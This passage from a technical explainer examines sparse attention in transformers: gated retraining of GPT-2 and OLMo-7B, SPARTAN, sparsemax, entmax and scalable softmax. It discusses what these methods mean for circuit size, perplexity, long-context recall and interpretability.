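Ordinary pretraining does not push a row's scores toward any particular level. Retraining can therefore close gates by lowering that level, even until a head reads from no tokens. Draye and colleagues rejected top-k attention partly because it lacks this flexibility, as it uses the same $k$ for every head and context.

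When the researchers first insert the gates, many are closed at random, and the model's predictions get worse. Adding a constant inside the sigmoid would start all the gates open, but Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary because the models recovered within a small number of training steps.

### Counting edges or counting paths

Removing an edge between two tokens doesn't stop information from travelling between them by way of a third. Suppose token 2 reads from token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 reads from token 2 in the second. Token 3 then depends on token 1, although neither layer has an edge between them. Since Lei and colleagues wanted to know which objects affect which, they counted such routes as well. For a model with $L$ layers, they computed

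$$\bar{G} = (G^{L} + I)\cdots(G^{2} + I)(G^{1} + I),$$

where $G^l$ is the table of gates in layer $l$ and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Entry $(i, j)$ of the product is the number of routes from token $j$ to token $i$. SPARTAN penalises the sum of these entries.

Draye and colleagues penalise only the sum of edges across layers, so their method can produce a model with few edges in each layer whose every output still depends on much of the text. If each token reads from one other token per layer, the number of tokens that can influence it may double with every layer, reaching 64 after six layers.

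### Holding the loss at a target

Lei and colleagues found that a fixed penalty is difficult to set. When it is too strong, the model closes all its connections and stops predicting anything useful. They instead set a limit on the prediction error and minimised the number of paths within that limit. Draye and colleagues do the same for language, minimising edges while the next-token loss $\mathcal{L}$ stays at or below a target $\tau$. In practice, they solve

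$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G^l| + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L} - \tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that changes during training. Training alternates between steps on $\theta$ and steps on $\lambda$. While the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and the model mostly works on its predictions. Once the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls, the edge count matters relatively more, and gates close until the loss is back at the limit.

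In the OLMo-7B training run, the pressure to remove edges grew slowly while the loss stayed at its target. After about 100,000 steps the loss spiked, the pressure eased automatically, and the model recovered.

Under this scheme, the researchers choose a target loss, and training determines the number of edges. The sparse models are therefore expected to reach roughly their target loss, and the empirical finding is how few edges they need to do so.

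### Checking the edges against a known answer

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on a version of the game Pong, a two-dimensional physics simulation called CREATE, and recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo. The true interactions are known in the simulated scenes, and people had labelled which vehicles mattered in the Waymo recordings, so they could compare the surviving edges with a reference graph. The graph error below is the number of edges that must be added or removed to match that graph.

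| | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, transformer | Graph error, SPARTAN | Graph error, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

To turn the transformer's attention weights into edges, the researchers chose the cutoff that best matched the correct graph, an advantage no one would have in practice. The transformer still had four to five times as many errors in the simulations. The gap is smaller for traffic, where the researchers describe the human labels as subjective.

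They also removed objects that should have made no difference. In CREATE, this changed the transformer's prediction error by 138 percent on average, and SPARTAN was the most robust of the models they compared. The surviving edges therefore provided some accurate information about the scenes and about what the model relied on.

A language model has no reference graph of this kind, because nobody can say which earlier words ought to affect the next one in an ordinary paragraph. The case for sparse attention in text therefore depends on the size and clarity of the circuits people find.

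### How many edges remain in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B

After retraining, an average of 0.22 percent of the edges in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent of those in OLMo-7B were open. Draye and colleagues do not say whether these are shares of all token pairs or only of the roughly half that the causal mask leaves visible. The two readings differ by about a factor of two, and the table converts the percentages under both.

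| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 64 | 512 |
| Share of edges open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss of the original model, and target | 3.48, 3.50 | 2.25, 2.29 |
| The same as perplexity | 32.5, 33.1 | 9.5, 9.9 |
| Open edges per token in each head, if the share is of visible pairs | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Open edges per token in each head, if the share is of the full table | 0.14 | 2.3 |

On either reading, a typical GPT-2 head has no open edges for most tokens, which fits the researchers' remark that GPT-2 has far fewer than one open edge per query. Each token has about 10 to 20 open edges across all 144 heads in GPT-2, and about 1,150 to 2,300 across the 1,024 heads in OLMo-7B.

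OLMo-7B's percentage of open edges is twice GPT-2's, but it has about 16 times as many open edges per token in each head. The percentages understate the difference because they depend on sequence length. A head that read from exactly one token at every position would have 3.1 percent of its visible edges open at length 64, but only 0.39 percent at length 512.

Perplexity rose by 2 percent for GPT-2 and 4 percent for OLMo-7B, which is small compared with the rise of about a quarter when Takahashi and colleagues limited the residual stream of their models to 64 active channels. The increases for GPT-2 and OLMo-7B may still understate how much sparsity raises perplexity. Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights for 1.2 million steps on sequences of 64 tokens, at least 20 billion tokens in total, and compared the result with the original GPT-2. An ordinary GPT-2 given the same extra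 training might well have reached a lower loss than 3.48. Comparing the sparse model with that one would separate the effect of the gates from the effect of more training.

OLMo-7B was retrained with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a smaller correction to each. Retraining took about 14 days for each model, on one H100 processor for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo-7B. The retrained models are unlikely to run faster than the originals, because the softmax still needs a score for every visible token. But the method avoids the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that weight-sparse models require, which is why it could be used on a model with 7 billion parameters.

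### Fewer heads for copying

To see whether sparse attention leads to smaller circuits, Draye and colleagues gave both versions of GPT-2 a copying test like the one used on Pythia, but with letters instead of numbers. They ranked the heads by activation patching, which swaps in a head's output from a different prompt and measures how the answer changes. Then they froze all but the highest-ranked heads and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

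Of 144 heads, the sparse model needed 9 and the original needed 61. The sparse model's heads are also directly readable, because each token attends to a single earlier position, always at the same distance. A copying head should do this in a string that repeats exactly, since the letter to copy is always one full repetition back.

The researchers repeated the test on other tasks. GPT-2 had to identify the indirect object in a sentence and to complete a year so that it came later than one already mentioned, as in "from the year 1363 to 13". OLMo-7B had to do a longer version of the indirect object task and to name an argument in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

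Retraining left about one in 455 edges in GPT-2 and one in 227 in OLMo-7B, so even a 97-fold reduction in circuit size is smaller than the reduction in the model's total edges. However, most edges in a dense model were probably negligible for any given task, and a test that counts only the edges needed for the answer already excludes them.

The sizes above come from ranking the heads or edges separately for each prompt. With one ranking for a whole task, the sparse models still had smaller circuits, except that the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on the task with years. Draye and colleagues suggest that the sparse GPT-2 uses different circuits for different prompts of the same task. If so, the task would take many explanations, even though each prompt would be easy to explain. This could cancel much of the benefit of smaller circuits for someone who wants to predict how a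 model will behave on new inputs.

The choice of ablation may also affect the comparison. In the first version of the paper, the researchers froze the excluded heads at their average output in the original models and at zero in the sparse ones. Both choices are reasonable, because a gated head often outputs exactly zero, but the tests for the two kinds of circuit differed slightly as a result. Keeping some heads and freezing the rest shows only that the kept heads are sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that components outside a circuit may still handle edge cases or make the computation more robust.

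### Following one feature to another

A list of heads shows where a computation happens but little about its content. To learn more about the content, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that approximates a model's MLP blocks using many features, only a few of which are active on any token. An attribution graph built from these features shows how strongly each one affects others on a particular prompt.

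Many of the connections in such a graph run between features at different tokens, so they must pass through attention, but the graph doesn't show which heads carry them. To find out, the researchers froze one attention component at a time and measured how much of each connection disappeared. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs within heads, to account for 90 percent of a connection. Closed edges have an effect of exactly zero on this measure, so the researchers could skip them, which cut the time to analyse a graph from several hours to several minutes.

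For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the graph has 82 features after pruning. Most fall into four groups: features for opposition, features for size, features that respond to bracketed tokens, and the final output "small". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs in late layers carry 80 percent of the size features' effect on "small". All five read from "large" and write to the last token in parallel. The original model uses more than forty heads for the same share.

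With only five pairs, the researchers could then ask why those heads attend to "large". The queries at the last token depend mainly on the bracket features, and the keys on the features for "large" and "opposite". The addition example lacked roughly this kind of explanation, which covers both what an edge carries and what produces its score.

Some of the difference between the models could come from their transcoders rather than from attention, because each model has its own transcoder with its own features. The researchers scored how well each transcoder approximates the real MLP blocks, and the sparse model's scored 0.82 on this prompt. Differences in the features seem unlikely to explain most of the 16-fold gap, given how few pairs are open in the sparse model.

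### What a closed edge can still do

The gate acts after the softmax, which leaves an indirect route through which a removed token can affect the output. The following argument is an analysis of the formula and not an experimental result. Written out, a head's averaged value is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

The gates appear only in the numerator. A closed token contributes no value, but its score remains in the denominator and so affects the weight of every open token. Suppose one token is open with a score of 1 and 63 others are closed. If the closed tokens all have a score of −0.5, the open token's weight is 6.6 percent. If they all have a score of −3, it is 46 percent. The output is seven times larger in the second case, although the table of open edges is the same in both.

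In principle, a model could carry information in the scores of tokens whose gates are closed, because those scores still affect the softmax weights. For example, a head could keep its gate open only for the first token, with a score of 1, and give each opening bracket a score of −0.5 and every other token a score of −10. In a head of size 64, a score of −0.5 means the gate is closed about 98 percent of the time. The first token's weight would be 82 percent when the text contains one bracket and 60 percent when it contains three. The head would be counting brackets with hardly more than one open edge, so the penalty would barely increase. Gao and colleagues found a circuit in which the size of an averaged value indicates how deeply a list is nested, so it is reasonable to suspect that other models use magnitudes in a similar way.

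One could test whether closed edges still have an effect through the softmax denominator in the trained models by holding each head's denominator at its average, or by swapping the closed tokens for others, and measuring how much the loss rises. If the loss hardly changed, the closed edges would be irrelevant. The copying and attribution results don't answer this question. Attribution graphs usually treat the attention pattern as fixed, which hides any effect that passes through the denominator.

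Gating also doesn't prevent dispersion, because the softmax denominator still includes tokens whose gates are closed. Even when every other gate is closed, an open token needs the same lead in score to get half the weight as it would in ordinary softmax attention. A model can compensate for a small weight with a larger value vector, but how much larger it needs to be depends on the length of the context.

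Placing the gate before the softmax would remove closed tokens from the denominator as well. The remaining weights would then have to add up to one, so a head could no longer output nothing by closing all its gates. The retrained models seem to use this ability, since they put less weight on the first token than the originals do. That would make sense if heads had been using the first token as an attention sink and can now close their gates instead.

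### Does the sparse model explain the original?

The sparse GPT-2 predicts text about as well as the original, but its circuits may not be a simplified version of the original's. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey to which Draye contributed, says the results suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. If most edges were noise, deleting them would reveal the computation that was already there. In the first version of their paper, Draye and colleagues also call the retraining a "cleaning" step, but they add that it reorganises the flow of information. If it does, the sparse model's circuits may be easier to follow because retraining created them.

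In one of their experiments, they took the original models and, without retraining, kept only the $k$ largest attention weights for each token in every head and set the rest to zero. Performance fell substantially, so the small weights contributed something, at least in combination. As described, the test does not rescale the remaining weights, so heads with spread-out attention also produce much smaller outputs, which may account for part of the drop. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all edges are noise.

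Draye and colleagues compared the circuits of the dense and sparse models and found an overlap of 40 to 50 percent for heads but only 5 to 10 percent for edges. The difference in circuit size may account for some of the mismatch. Even so, an edge from the sparse model's circuit is usually absent from the original's, and heads are a better but still unreliable guide to the original circuit.

The training objective compares the sparse model's predictions with the text, not with the original model's predictions, values or attention patterns, so it does not push the two models to agree internally. Two models with the same average loss can make different mistakes, and they can reach the same answer in different ways, as the pair of addition models did. The analysis of "The opposite of 'large' is" offers some evidence of internal agreement, because Draye and colleagues report that it matches earlier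 work on how a dense model handles the same kind of prompt. But this is only one prompt, and the agreement is more about which features matter than about which edges carry them.

The problem does not arise if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because its circuits then describe the model that produces the outputs. This is realistic when the sparse model has only slightly higher loss and costs about the same to run. People would also need to check that it behaves well wherever the original did. Someone who has to explain a model already in use can treat the sparse version only as a source of hypotheses and must test each one on the original.

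### Short texts and average losses

Sixty-four tokens of English are about 50 words. A typical token in such a sequence can attend to around 30 others, so the model seldom needs to find a name from several pages back or combine facts from different paragraphs. GPT-2 can handle 1,024 tokens, but Draye and colleagues say in the first version that they kept sequences short for computational reasons. Short sequences probably make it easier for the model to work without most edges, because there are fewer useful distant tokens to attend to.

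OLMo-7B, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, is a better test than GPT-2, trained on 64, and each of its heads does keep many more edges per token. But the two models also differ in size, training data and method of retraining, so the comparison doesn't show how the number of edges grows with length. Llama 3.2 1B was also tested at 8,192 tokens, but the circuit comparisons use only GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. Measuring the effect of length would require retraining the same model at several lengths with the same allowed increase in loss.

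An average loss can also hide the failure of a particular ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, which would make the right answer about 150 times less likely. The average would rise by 0.005 nats, a quarter of the increase that the target for GPT-2 allows. Benchmarks can catch such failures if they test the right ability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, performance after attention-sparse training stays close to the original. But many standard benchmarks consist of short questions that a model can often answer from a few key words. Draye and colleagues call for a fuller study of larger models and of tasks that need very dense or long-range attention.

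Some of those tasks may conflict with the penalty. In a sequence of 64 tokens, a head that averages evenly over all visible tokens at every token has 2,080 open edges. The whole sparse GPT-2 has about 660 on average, or 1,300 if the percentage refers to the full table, which is too few for even one such head. Yet the bracket-counting head of Gao and colleagues averages this way and is easy to explain. A model under this penalty has to use another method, perhaps combining information over several layers or passing it through the denominator, and that could be harder to explain.

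Draye and colleagues leave open whether a penalty during pretraining would produce different or simpler circuits. The addition model and SPARTAN both learned with sparse attention from the start, so this is possible on a small scale. A language model would pose two further difficulties. The first is choosing a target for the loss. Retraining can take the target from the existing model, but SPARTAN's came from a fully connected model, so pretraining a sparse model this way might require training a dense one first. The second is that closing little-used edges early could block patterns that heads would learn later, as the Markov-chain experiments of Yüksel and colleagues suggest. SPARTAN's multiplier reduces this risk because it starts high and keeps the pressure on edges low until the predictions are good.

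## Replacing or sharpening the softmax

Draye and colleagues kept the softmax and added a switch after it. Another option is to replace the exponential with a function that can output zero, so that a head can drop tokens without a switch. A smaller change is to keep the softmax but first multiply the scores by a constant greater than one, which shrinks small weights but leaves all of them positive.

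### Sparsemax and its threshold

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed choosing the attention weights that lie closest to the scores themselves. If $\Delta$ is the set of probability vectors (lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one), then

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\; \lVert p - s \rVert^2.$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto $\Delta$. For three tokens, $\Delta$ is a triangle in three-dimensional space, the scores are a point in that space, and sparsemax returns the point of the triangle nearest to them. One weight is zero when the returned point lies on a side of the triangle, and two are zero when it is a corner.

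The projection amounts to subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

$$p_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \tau).$$

Let $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \dots$ be the scores sorted from highest to lowest, and let $k$ be the largest index for which $1 + k\,s_{(k)}$ exceeds the sum of the top $k$ scores. Then $\tau$ is that sum minus one, divided by $k$.

For the earlier scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the test passes at $k = 2$ because $2.6 > 1.8$, and fails at $k = 3$ because $1.3 < 1.9$. Two tokens therefore keep a nonzero weight, the threshold is $(1.8 - 1)/2 = 0.4$, and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

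No weight can exceed 1, so the threshold is at most 1 below the top score. Any token that trails the top score by 1 or more therefore gets exactly zero weight, and a token that leads all the others by at least 1 gets all the weight, however many others there are. A softmax head needs a lead of 10.1 to put 99 percent of its weight on one of 256 tokens, and a larger lead in a longer context.

A token below the threshold also has no effect on the weights of the others. If the third score fell from 0.1 to −10, the row would still be 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Sparsemax therefore avoids the leak in the gated softmax, where a closed token still counts in the denominator. But the weights must add up to one, so every row has at least one open edge. No sparsemax head can be as sparse as the retrained GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues, which averages about a tenth of an edge per row.

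### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how readily they produce zeros:

$$p_j = \big[\max(0,\; (\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau)\big]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ again makes the weights add up to one. At $\alpha = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. A token gets zero weight if its score is at least $1/(\alpha - 1)$ below the highest score, a gap of 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 10 for $\alpha = 1.1$. It can also get zero with a smaller gap if enough other tokens have high scores. In the running example, $\alpha = 1.5$ gives weights of 0.529, 0.394 and 0.077, and the third token would get zero only if its score fell below about −0.51.

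In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) used entmax in a transformer and gave each head its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, learned along with the model's weights. They trained translation models on four language pairs. With a learned $\alpha$, the models scored 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than softmax on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5, they scored higher than softmax on three pairs and slightly lower on the fourth. So the zeros did not reduce translation quality overall, although most of the gains were small.

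Only some heads became sparse. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, the learned values of $\alpha$ formed two groups, one near 2 and one between 1 and 1.5. Many heads gave every token a positive weight, and attention was denser overall in the decoder, which generates the translation. Correia and colleagues speculate that because the decoder can attend only to what it has generated so far, it has fewer tokens to draw on and would lose too much by dropping some. Language models like GPT-2 have the same restriction.

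Several heads had clear roles. One usually attended to its own token, but when a word was split into several tokens, it spread its weight over them. Measured by the most weight that any token gives to the rest of its own word, the best such head scored 89.8 percent with a learned $\alpha$, while no softmax head exceeded 80 percent. The gains were slight for other roles. Heads that attend to the previous token gave it a median of 95.9 percent of their weight, against 93.5 percent in the softmax model. A head that links question words to the question mark gave the question mark 99.5 percent, against 98.5 percent with softmax, and its learned $\alpha$ was 1.05, which is nearly softmax. When a token is easy to single out, a softmax head can be almost as selective.

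### How many tokens survive at the start of training

These functions also change what a head does before training. Suppose 256 tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting the expected total weight to one gives the threshold, which determines how many tokens score above it. The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for a residual stream with 20 of 2,048 channels active per token.

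| Function | Tokens with nonzero weight, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Tokens with nonzero weight, $\sigma = 1$ | Nonzero channels in the average, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 256 | 256 | about 1,880 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | about 200 | about 13 | about 245 |
| Sparsemax | about 22 | about 3 | about 60 |

At ordinary score sizes, an untrained sparsemax head would therefore mix only about three tokens and leave the stream nearly as sparse as before. But those three tokens would be random, because the scores don't mean anything before training.

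### The gradient of a token that receives zero

For sparsemax, Martins and Astudillo derive

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/k & i = j \text{ and } p_i > 0, \\ -1/k & i \ne j \text{ and both weights are positive}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens with positive weight. The loss gradient on a kept token's score is then $g \cdot (v_j - \hat v)$, where $g$ is the gradient on the head's averaged value, as before, and $\hat v$ is the plain average of the values that the head keeps. The softmax version has an extra factor of $p_j$, which is tiny at the start of training. When 256 tokens share the weight equally, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is 0.0039 for softmax, 0.062 for entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, and 0.996 for sparsemax. A kept token can therefore gain or lose weight quickly from the first step.

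The gradient for a dropped token is exactly zero. In the running example, raising the third score from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing, so this row provides no training signal for that score, even if a higher one would help. As in top-k attention, the token can return only through updates made for other tokens or texts. But an entmax weight shrinks smoothly to zero as the score approaches the threshold, whereas a token that drops out of the top $k$ can lose a sizeable weight at once.

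Learned values of $\alpha$ suggest that zero attention weights are a handicap early in training. In the models of Correia and colleagues, $\alpha$ started at random values and fell in most heads at first, making them denser. After about 1,000 steps, some heads reversed and became sparse. One head's $\alpha$ fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2, among the highest in the model. Correia and colleagues suggest that dense attention helps while the network is still uncertain. This fits the Markov-chain experiments of Yüksel and colleagues, where heads came to use some relevant tokens only late in training. A model with $\alpha$ fixed at 2 can start dense only by keeping its scores almost identical.

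### Making entmax fast

For years entmax was slower than softmax. A graphics processor can compute the softmax denominator as a running sum in one pass over the scores. The entmax threshold generally can't be computed this way, so software has to search for it. *AdaSplash* (2025) explains that a straightforward program writes the full table of scores to slow memory and reads it back at every step of the search. Correia and colleagues' models trained at 90 percent of softmax's speed with a fixed $\alpha$ of 1.5 and at 75 percent with a learned one, but they were trained on single sentences, where the table is small.

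*AdaSplash* reduces this traffic and skips all-zero blocks of the table. Its successor, *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), also shortens the search for the threshold. It rescales the scores so that the threshold must lie between 0 and 1, then uses fast on-chip memory to count how many scores fall into each of eight bins. These counts give an estimate of the threshold that is less than one bin too low and never too high, so it cannot exclude a token that should have weight. One or two further passes then find the exact value.

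Gonçalves and colleagues report training steps at least as fast as those of FlashAttention-2, a widely used, fast implementation of softmax attention, once more than about 60 percent of the blocks are empty. The backward pass skips the same blocks because tokens with zero weight have zero gradient, which also means that these tokens receive no training signal.

A block is empty only if every edge in it is zero. If one edge in a thousand were open at random, fewer than 2 percent of 64-by-64 blocks would be empty, so the method is useful only if the open edges cluster. They cluster to some extent in text, where many heads attend mainly to nearby tokens.

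### Multiplying the scores

Sharpening keeps the softmax and multiplies every score in a row by a factor $c$ greater than 1. Many papers describe this as lowering the temperature, which is $1/c$. Multiplication widens the gaps between scores and so moves weight to the leaders. If $H$ is the entropy of the row, its rate of change is

$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -\,c\,\text{Var}_p(s),$$

where the variance of the scores is taken with the attention weights as probabilities. The right side is negative unless all scores are equal, so a larger factor always lowers the effective number of tokens. Veličković and colleagues prove the same result in terms of temperature. No factor produces a zero, however, because $e^{c\,s_j}$ is positive for every finite $c$ and $s_j$. The table shows both facts for the three-token example.

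| Function | Attention weights | Effective number of tokens | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $c = 1$ | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | 2.82 | 3 |
| Softmax, $c = 4$ | 0.677, 0.304, 0.019 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Softmax, $c = 20$ | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000000015 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Sparsemax, $c = 1$ | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.96 | 2 |
| Sparsemax, $c = 5$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only rounding can still turn a weight into zero, if the factor is large enough.

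#### A temperature that depends on entropy

Veličković and colleagues tested sharpening on their task of finding the highest-priority item in a set. Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the top-scoring item, but on large sets that is often the wrong one. They instead collected cases in which the correct item did not have the highest score, found the temperature that maximised its weight in each, and fitted a curve that gives the factor from the entropy of the row:

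$$c = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4.$$

The factor is about 1.3 for a row with an entropy of 1 and about 2.1 for a row with an entropy of 2, and it never falls below 1.

Without further training, the rule raised the trained network's accuracy from 70.1 to 72.5 percent on sets of 512 items, from 53.8 to 57.7 percent on 1,024, and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent on 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but small. The curve drops back below 1 at an entropy of about 5.9, so rows with more than roughly 400 effective tokens get no sharpening, although they need it most. This may be one reason the gains are small.

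The same rule did not work when they applied it to the trained language model Gemma 2B on a test of 30 algorithms, because numbers often span several tokens and a head should not focus its attention on just one token. The model performed better on nearly all of the algorithms when they also used the rule during fine-tuning, presumably because it could adjust its scores to the new softmax. They call the method ad hoc and stress that their dispersion theorem still applies to it.

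#### A factor that grows with the context

Dispersion follows from a fixed limit on the spread of the scores, so a factor that increases with the number of visible tokens $n$ can prevent it. Chiang and Cholak proposed a logarithmic factor in 2022, according to *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025). Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, reached the same form by experiment. He gave a language model a separate learnable factor for every context length from 1 to 1,024, and after training the factors closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable softmax therefore uses

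$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{(a \ln n)\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{(a \ln n)\,s_{il}}} = \frac{n^{a\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} n^{a\,s_{il}}},$$

where each head learns its own constant $a$.

With this factor, the lead a token needs to get half the weight no longer grows with length. A token that leads $n - 1$ tied others by $g$ reaches half when $n^{a g} = n - 1$, so $g$ is about $1/a$ for any $n$. The ceiling on a single weight changes from $e^R/n$ to $n^{aR - 1}$, which doesn't fall with length if $a$ is at least $1/R$. For the average spread in Gemma 2B, 5.69, that minimum is about 0.18.

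If instead all the scores in a row are less than $1/a$ from one another, every weight still goes to zero as the context grows. A head can therefore keep averaging over the whole context when the task requires it, as the bracket-counting head of Gao and colleagues does.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on about 419 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. The scaled version had 144 extra parameters and ended with a training loss about 0.008 nats lower, a small gain. Scaling helped more on long inputs. In one test, the model had to recall a seven-digit number assigned to a city in a sentence somewhere in the context. The softmax model failed beyond short contexts, while the scaled model still answered fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. In an example with 8,000 tokens, none of the softmax model's heads gave the number more than a trace of attention weight.

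Some of this gap comes from the test conditions. To run the models on long inputs, Nakanishi changed a constant in their position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining them, and this alone made the softmax model worse even at short lengths. The comparison therefore measures tolerance of that change as well as resistance to dispersion. Switching a model to scalable softmax during late pretraining or afterwards gave only part of the benefit.

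### Entmax that adapts to length

Entmax has a different problem with long contexts. Random scores spread out as their number grows, with an expected range of about $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, while the window in which tokens can survive stays the same. A head that keeps a sensible share of the tokens at the training length may therefore keep too few at a greater length. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, multiply the scores by

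$$c_n = \delta + \beta\,(\ln n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token's vector, with $\beta$ always positive and $\delta$ set to 1. A positive $\gamma$ sharpens attention as the context grows, and a negative one softens it. With $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the factor exactly cancels the growing range of random scores. When they let the heads of a small language model learn their own scaling with length, the heads differed widely, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them badly.

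Vasylenko and colleagues also prove that entmax attention need not disperse. Adding a token to the context always lowers every existing softmax weight, but under entmax it leaves them unchanged if the new token scores low enough. If each row of the attention matrix has at most $k$ nonzero weights, the effective number of tokens cannot exceed $k$, and the number of routes through $L$ layers grows as $k^L$ instead of $n^L$. With 10 tokens kept out of 1,000, four layers have $10^4$ routes instead of $10^{12}$. This reduction depends on $k$ staying small, which entmax doesn't guarantee, because any number of tokens can tie for the top score and receive equal weights.

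The next table compares four of the functions they tested. In the associative recall task, small models trained on 64-token sequences look up the values that belong to given keys. The language models have 420 million parameters and trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The last two columns show their perplexity on scientific papers and their success at finding a passkey in filler text, both at eight times the training length.

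| Function | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Perplexity, 16K tokens | Passkey found, 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 12.71 | 0.8% |
| Scalable softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 12.31 | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 10.07 | 1.2% |
| Length-adapted entmax | 99.0% | 95.3% | 10.01 | 97.4% |

The zeros seem to help with perplexity and the scaling with passkey retrieval. Entmax without scaling gives nearly all the improvement in perplexity but hardly ever retrieves the passkey, whereas scalable softmax, which has no zeros, retrieves it three times out of four. Perplexity averages over thousands of predictions and evidently improves when heads ignore most of a long text, while retrieving the passkey is a single lookup that fails unless the right token still receives attention.

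The combined method is not best on every task. On copying a sequence 64 times the training length, scalable softmax scored highest, at 95.8 percent, while length-adapted entmax scored 86.6 percent, about the same as softmax. The copying figures for plain entmax are identical to its figures for reversing a sequence, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake. On sorting, every method fell to zero at eight times the training length. At ordinary lengths, the four language models performed about equally well.

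Position also affects which tokens get zero weight. In half the heads of these models, a token's score is reduced in proportion to its distance from the current token. Under softmax, this penalty only shrinks the weights of distant tokens. Under entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$, a token whose content scores no higher than that of the other tokens gets exactly zero weight once the penalty reaches 2. If the penalty is 1/64 per token, this happens at 128 or more positions back. Anyone tracing that head can then leave the zero-weight tokens out of the explanation, which a small softmax weight would not justify.

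### Do zeros make attention an explanation?

A zero in the attention pattern proves that a head took nothing from the vector at that position, but not that the word there had no effect on the output. Other words may have contributed to the vector, and the word may have reached the output by another route. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this distinction matters in practice.

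They trained classifiers on film reviews from IMDb, on single sentences labelled by sentiment, and on newsgroup posts labelled by topic. An encoder, either a recurrent network that reads in both directions or a transformer with two layers and one head, turned the text into one internal vector per word. Attention then averaged these vectors, with weights from softmax, sparsemax or a variant with adjustable sparsity, and the classifier predicted the label from this average. To measure how much a word mattered, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to the word's embedding, or removed the word and recorded the change in the prediction.

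The link between words and the internal vectors at the same positions was weak with every attention function. To see whether a vector depended mainly on one word, the researchers calculated the entropy of the words' influence on it, scaled so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. For the transformer on film reviews, the value was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 200-word text, 0.72 is equivalent to about 45 words influencing each vector equally, so a head that attends to one vector may be drawing on dozens of words.

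The next table gives the rank correlation between attention weights and the gradient measure of importance on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Sparse attention was a better guide to which vectors mattered. This is partly automatic, since a vector with zero weight also has a zero gradient in the recurrent model. In most comparisons, sparse attention was a worse guide to which words mattered, although for the recurrent network on single sentences, the correlation with words rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

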